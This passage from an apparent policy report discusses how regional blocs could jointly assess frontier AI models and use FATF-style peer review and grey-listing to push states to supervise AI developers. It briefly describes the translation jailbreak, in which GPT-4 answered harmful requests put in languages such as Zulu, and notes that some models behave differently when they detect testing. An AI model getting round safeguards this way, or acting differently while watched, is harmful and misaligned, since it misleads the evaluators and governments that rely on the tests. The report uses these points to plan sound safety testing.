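| ASEAN | Singapore's AI safety institute, which has led joint tests with institutes abroad | Most other members have little to contribute yet |
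| GCC | Universities and state-backed laboratories in the UAE and Saudi Arabia that train their own models | The same governments own or invest in AI companies |
| Mercosur | Brazilian universities, and a data protection authority that has dealt with large AI developers | No known government body for testing frontier models |
| African Union | Kenya, a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes; university researchers in several countries | Few staff and little computing capacity |

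ASEAN could start joint assessments soonest, with Singapore leading the first ones. The planned ASEAN AI Safety Network could bring the region's specialists together every few months. The Gulf has more money and computers than the other regions, but its testers would need protection from pressure by ministers who want a particular company's data centre.

A country with a small office can take part. In 2021 Namibia's medicines regulator had 17 staff, six of whom worked on Zazibona assessments. Smaller members could similarly send one or two people to work beside Singapore's testers and learn enough to question an opinion before relying on it.

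A regional bloc would do better to rely on British, American or European results than to repeat tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, if those governments agree to share them. Such tests require rare expertise and sometimes secret information. The bloc could add more by testing models in local languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that they could often get GPT-4 to answer harmful requests it refused in English by translating them into languages such as Zulu. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but they still have less data and fewer testers for Khmer or Hausa than for English. Kenya and Singapore have already taken part in joint tests across several languages.

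#### What access testers would need

Testers can use the ordinary paid service to try harmful requests in many languages and check whether the safeguards hold when users try to get round them. They would need the developer's permission to go much further, since most companies forbid or limit such attempts in their terms of use.

To measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, testers need a version without the usual refusals. Otherwise, they may measure only how well the current safeguards work. They also need high usage limits, the model's written reasoning where it exists, and the results of the developer's own tests, with enough detail to repeat a sample of those tests. For models that act as agents, testers need logs of each step and a secure environment in which to run the models.

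Testers rarely need a copy of a model's weights. A new regional office that held the weights would be an attractive target for thieves, and a developer could reasonably refuse to hand them over. The testers could instead work on the developer's computers under an agreement that bars the company from watching the tests.

### Why AI is a harder case than medicine

Zazibona has mostly assessed generics, which are copies of known medicines. They made up 274 of its first 289 products, and only four were new drugs. To approve a generic, regulators mainly need to know that it is well made and that the body absorbs it like the original, and they have an agreed statistical test for absorption. A new frontier model is more like a new drug, except that no agreed test exists for most of its risks.

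If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A joint opinion could therefore give nine governments the same false confidence, when separate reviews might have caught the mistake. The opinion should record what the testers tried, how long they spent and what the model did, but should not certify the model as safe.

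Approval also stays valid longer for a tablet than for a model, because a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, give it new tools or replace it under the same name. Medicines regulators do reopen old cases. Since March 2019, for example, Zazibona's members have been checking for harmful impurities in blood-pressure drugs already on sale. For AI, the developer would have to report important changes as they happened, and the opinion would need an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test.

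Botswana's signed declaration that a drug file has not changed could also work for AI models. The developer would declare that customers were using the version the testers had examined, and a digital fingerprint of the weights would make it easier to prove later that a declaration was false. The precaution is worthwhile because Sithole and colleagues found that some drug companies sent different files to different countries despite the rule against it.

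The hardest part would be persuading developers to participate. A company cannot legally sell a medicine without approval, so submitting one file instead of nine saves it a lot of work. Frontier developers already sell their models in nearly all of these countries without submitting a file, so a joint assessment would only add to their work.

That would change if several members first passed their own requirements. Vietnam has an AI law, and if its neighbours each wrote a different one, developers might ask for a common file, as vaccine makers did. Governments could also limit their purchases to models with a current regional opinion. If documents written for California or the EU counted towards the file, the extra work would mostly be answering questions and giving access.

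Even then, a joint file would cover only the models that developers submit, which would leave out internal research models like the one in the Hugging Face hack. If the agents in the test case ran on a model the injured state had already assessed, that state would know whom to call and roughly what the model could do, but it would still depend on the developer or the host state to stop the agents.

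## Peer review and public listing of states that fall short

A bloc with no regulator of its own can check which members supervise AI developers properly and publish the names of those that don't. Governments have used this method against money laundering since 2000. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine a state, but many governments have rewritten their laws to get off its "grey list" of countries with weak controls, because banks and investors treat listed countries as risky.

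The African Union and ASEAN have also reviewed their members, but a bad result had no consequences for the member, and the reviews changed much less. For AI, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying countries in a similar way to FATF. No government appears to have adopted the proposal.

### How FATF lists a country

The G7 governments created FATF in 1989. Its roughly 40 members include the United States, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, and the GCC belongs as an organisation. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to other countries, so about 200 jurisdictions take part. The regional bodies' memberships do not match those of the four blocs. For example, FATF worked with the Middle East and North Africa body to evaluate Oman and with the Latin American body to evaluate Argentina, according to The Paypers'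 *FATF concludes plenary, marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*.

The method has five steps:

1. Members agree on 40 recommendations. For example, banks must know who their customers are and report suspicious payments.
2. Experts from other governments evaluate a country. They read its laws, then visit and interview regulators, police and banks.
3. The evaluators give two sets of ratings. One covers whether the country's laws meet each of the 40 recommendations. The other covers 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors actually convict money launderers.
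4. A country with poor enough ratings faces a closer review. In the last round of evaluations, failing 20 of the 40 recommendations was enough, as was a "low" rating on six of the 11 outcomes. The country normally has a year to improve.
5. If it does not improve enough, FATF puts it on the grey list. The country commits to fix its weaknesses "within agreed timeframes", as FATF (2026) describes it, and leaves the list once inspectors confirm that it has. A country that refuses to cooperate can go on a separate black list.

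The second set of ratings matters because passing a law is easier than applying it. In a 2022 review of its own system, FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that most were still much weaker on outcomes.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list as of June. Half belong to the four blocs, including Kuwait, Vietnam, Laos, Bolivia, Kenya and Angola, if we count Venezuela, which Mercosur has suspended. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, reports that FATF removed Algeria and Namibia, which had completed their action plans, at its June meeting.

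Banks respond when a country is grey-listed, even though FATF does not ask anyone to stop doing business with it. Their own regulators can fine them heavily for handling dirty money, and the list is an easy way to judge risk. A bank may ask more questions about each payment, or close the accounts it holds for banks in the listed country. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement".

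### What a listing costs

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when FATF lists a country. In an economy that produces $100 billion a year, inflows would fall by about $1.9 billion per quarter around the time of listing.

The weaknesses that put a country on the list may deter investors anyway, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate their effect from that of the list itself. They used data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging economies, 28 of which FATF had listed. They had 2,842 possible control variables, such as credit ratings, exchange rates and American interest rates, which is too many for an ordinary regression. They therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction, to find the variables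 that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for both sets.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. The estimate falls to 4.8% if the period studied covers only one quarter on either side of the announcement, and rises to 8.2% if it covers four. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from the time around a listing, so a few unusual countries could have influenced the result.

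Other studies of public listing have mostly found smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold cite a 2009 study by Kudrle, which found that listing had little systematic effect on banking in 38 tax havens, and a 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad.

In the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) put the fall in inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million per quarter in the same $100 billion economy. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Their estimate deliberately leaves out much of what happens earlier, when banks can see a listing coming. The full effect is therefore probably larger, though the IMF figure looks like the upper end of the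 plausible range.

Inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in those more open to trade and foreign capital, so a rich country may lose less from being listed.

### The United Arab Emirates

In a 2020 evaluation, FATF and its regional partner found that the UAE rarely prosecuted the kinds of money laundering it was most exposed to as a financial centre and gold market. FATF put the UAE on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024.

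The UAE began its reforms before the listing. In 2021 it set up a national office to coordinate them, and Dubai opened a specialised money-laundering court. The government also made companies register their real owners. After the listing, it made estate agents report large cash purchases and gold refiners check where their metal came from. It fined more companies and asked other countries for evidence more often, which FATF had specifically demanded.

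Critics argue that the UAE remained a convenient place to hide money. In 2022 Dubai police arrested two of the Gupta brothers, whom South Africa wanted on corruption charges, but a court refused to extradite them in 2023. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted to keep the UAE on the EU's own high-risk list, where it stayed until 2025. In May 2024 journalists used leaked property records to show that people under sanctions or accused of serious crimes owned homes in Dubai. The charity Swissaid estimated that about two thirds of the gold the UAE imported from Africa in 2022 had left its country of origin illegally.

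The property records and gold figures date from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the UAE when FATF removed it from the list. The Gupta case is better evidence because it happened while the UAE was listed and had strong reason to look cooperative.

Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose despite the listing, from about $21 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2023, according to United Nations figures. It might have risen faster without it, but a financial loss can't be the main reason the UAE acted. Its government probably cared more about its reputation as a financial centre and about what might happen if it stayed on the list for years.

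### Reviews that cost nothing to fail

African governments launched the African Peer Review Mechanism in 2003 to assess how well they governed. Each government that joins starts by assessing itself. A team of outside experts then visits and writes a report, which the leaders of the other participating states discuss with the country's leader. The country also draws up a plan to fix its problems.

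More than 40 of the African Union's 55 members have joined the African Peer Review Mechanism, but only about 25 had completed a first review after two decades. The reports could be very good. Reviewers warned of ethnic tension in Kenya before the violence that followed the 2007 election, and of hostility to foreigners in South Africa a year before mobs killed dozens of people in 2008. South Africa's government had rejected the finding. Neither government faced a penalty for failing to act on the warning.

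ASEAN used a scorecard to track progress towards its Economic Community, a plan for a single market by the end of 2015. Members reported on themselves, and the secretariat added up the results. The published scorecards gave little detail on which members were behind on which measures. ASEAN reported that members had carried out 73.6% of the measures due in 2008 and 2009. By the end of 2011, they had carried out only 67.5% of all those due since 2008.

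In October 2015 ASEAN reported that its members had completed 469 of 506 priority measures, or 92.7%. It had narrowed its focus to these from a full list of 611, of which members had completed 486, or 79.5%. A measure could also count as complete once governments had signed or ratified something, even if companies noticed no difference at the border.

| | FATF | African Peer Review Mechanism | ASEAN scorecard |
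|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Experts from other governments | The state itself, then outside experts | The members themselves |
| Who takes part | About 200 jurisdictions | More than 40 African states | All ASEAN members |
| What the public sees | Ratings for each country and a list of failures | A report on each reviewed country | Mostly regional percentages |
| What failure costs | Lost investment and slower payments | Embarrassment | Almost nothing |

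The African reviews suggest that honest outside experts are not enough if nobody acts on their reports. The ASEAN scorecard failed at a more basic level because readers could not tell which government to blame.

### A certificate for countries

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards. Each country would put them into its own law and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would audit whether it did so properly. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

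The standards could, for example, require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The EU's current threshold for models is ten times higher, and California's a hundred times higher. Under the proposal, the model threshold would have to change as algorithms improved.

A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still impose any penalties itself. This arrangement would suit most members of the four blocs.

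The proposal borrows most directly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government does not meet the UN agency's standards. Countries that want those routes therefore have a strong reason to meet them.

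#### Who would impose the cost

Under Trager and colleagues' strictest version, a country would have to put the trade limits into its own law to get a certificate. The limits would then apply automatically unless governments agreed to lift them. Governments, which are reluctant to act against neighbours in regional courts, would not have to decide each time whether to punish one.

But an airline has to land its planes somewhere, whereas AI reaches users over the internet and ends up inside other products. An exporter might not know which model wrote part of its software, let alone where the developer trained it. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would find software harder to control than physical goods.

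The larger problem is that most frontier developers are in two countries. If the United States failed its audit, every certified country would have to give up American models and products made with them. A small bloc that did this would harm itself far more than it harmed the United States, and even the EU would hesitate to do it.

FATF has never put a G7 country on its grey list. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime specialist, wants FATF to apply higher standards to the financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows", according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). Powerful members can also use the list against others, as in 2018, when FATF listed Pakistan at the request of the United States.

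Certification would work better against a country that hosts data centres but depends on others for chips, which in the test case would be the host state. A chip-exporting government could make future sales to that country conditional on a certificate.

An AI list should also leave out countries that pose little risk, a lesson FATF learned from experience. Under criteria announced in October 2024, FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries, and those with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion, and it normally leaves out the least developed countries (FATF, 2024). An AI organisation could similarly audit only countries with a frontier developer or a large amount of computing capacity, which would spare most African states the work of an audit and the risk of a bad rating.

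#### Whether the United States and China would accept audits

Both countries already let foreign experts evaluate their controls on money laundering. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) reported that the United States fell short on eight of FATF's 40 recommendations, three of which it did not meet at all. Evaluators were due to visit again in March 2026 and present their conclusions in October. Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether FATF would ever list the country and whether Washington would respond to criticism with "reform or bluster".

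The American case also shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. In March 2024 FATF raised the United States from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" on the transparency of company ownership. A law requiring companies to report their owners had taken effect that January. The law now covers only foreign entities, according to an OECD report described by WealthBriefingAsia.

AI audits would be harder to accept because they could expose commercial and military secrets. To reduce this risk, Trager and colleagues proposed that national regulators inspect the companies and international auditors inspect only the regulators. They also suggested reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Even so, they expected those states to withhold some information that would improve the standards.

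Neither the United States nor China seems close to agreeing to peer review. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later AI executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement "focused mainly on self-regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a large role in governing AI and has proposed a new international organisation, but it does not appear to have offered to let foreigners audit how it supervises its developers.

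Trager and colleagues thought a smaller group of countries might have to start without the United States and China. That group could still check its own members, including those that host American or Chinese companies' data centres.

#### What an auditor could see

FATF's evaluators can count thousands of suspicious payment reports, investigations and convictions. A country might have only one or two frontier AI developers and no serious incident in a given year. An auditor could not easily tell whether a year without incidents meant that supervision was good or that the regulator had not investigated.

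Without seeing a model's weights, an auditor could still learn from the regulator's files which documents it had requested, whether anyone with technical skills had read them, which tests it had repeated, and what it had done when a result looked wrong. The auditor could also choose a known incident, such as the Hugging Face hack, and trace how the regulator responded.

An auditor would find it harder to detect activity that the regulator had missed. Trager and colleagues suggested that the new organisation could track the location and ownership of advanced chips. An auditor could then ask about a large data centre that did not appear in the regulator's records. Auditors could not tell from chip records alone whether a company had trained a dangerous model, but they could use them to decide where to look.

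FATF's timetable would also be far too slow for AI. Its current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take almost six years. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would double about twenty times in those years. AI reviews would be needed every year, and again soon after any serious incident. Annual reviews might be affordable with so few countries to cover.

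A bloc could run such reviews itself, much as FATF's regional bodies do. For instance, Singapore and two other ASEAN members could send a small team to review how Malaysia supervises the data centres in Johor, and publish the ratings. The other members could then refuse to rely on a poorly rated country's model assessments. That would hurt the country, though much less than losing access to chips or capital.

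### The calls of November 2026

Governments have recently moved towards common AI standards, but not towards audits of each other. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, lists nine countries, of which only Bahrain and Sierra Leone belong to the four blocs.

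The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which many existing laws may not cover. The declaration recognises that laws should specify who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses a border.

The Paris Call leaves supervision to "competent national authorities", which is close to what Trager and colleagues had in mind. But it provides no way to check whether those authorities do their job, and no penalty for a country whose authorities don't. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it also sets no shared limits on risk. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

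Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported.

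The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said companies should be accountable, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. A certification system would need common baselines first, since auditors cannot rate a country without an agreed standard. But a year is very short for a UN negotiation, and the United States could refuse to take part.

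Participants in Barbados also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. This proposal could matter more to the blocs, because a bloc that ran such a pool could make access depend on a satisfactory review. A member that failed would then lose access to computing power it wanted.
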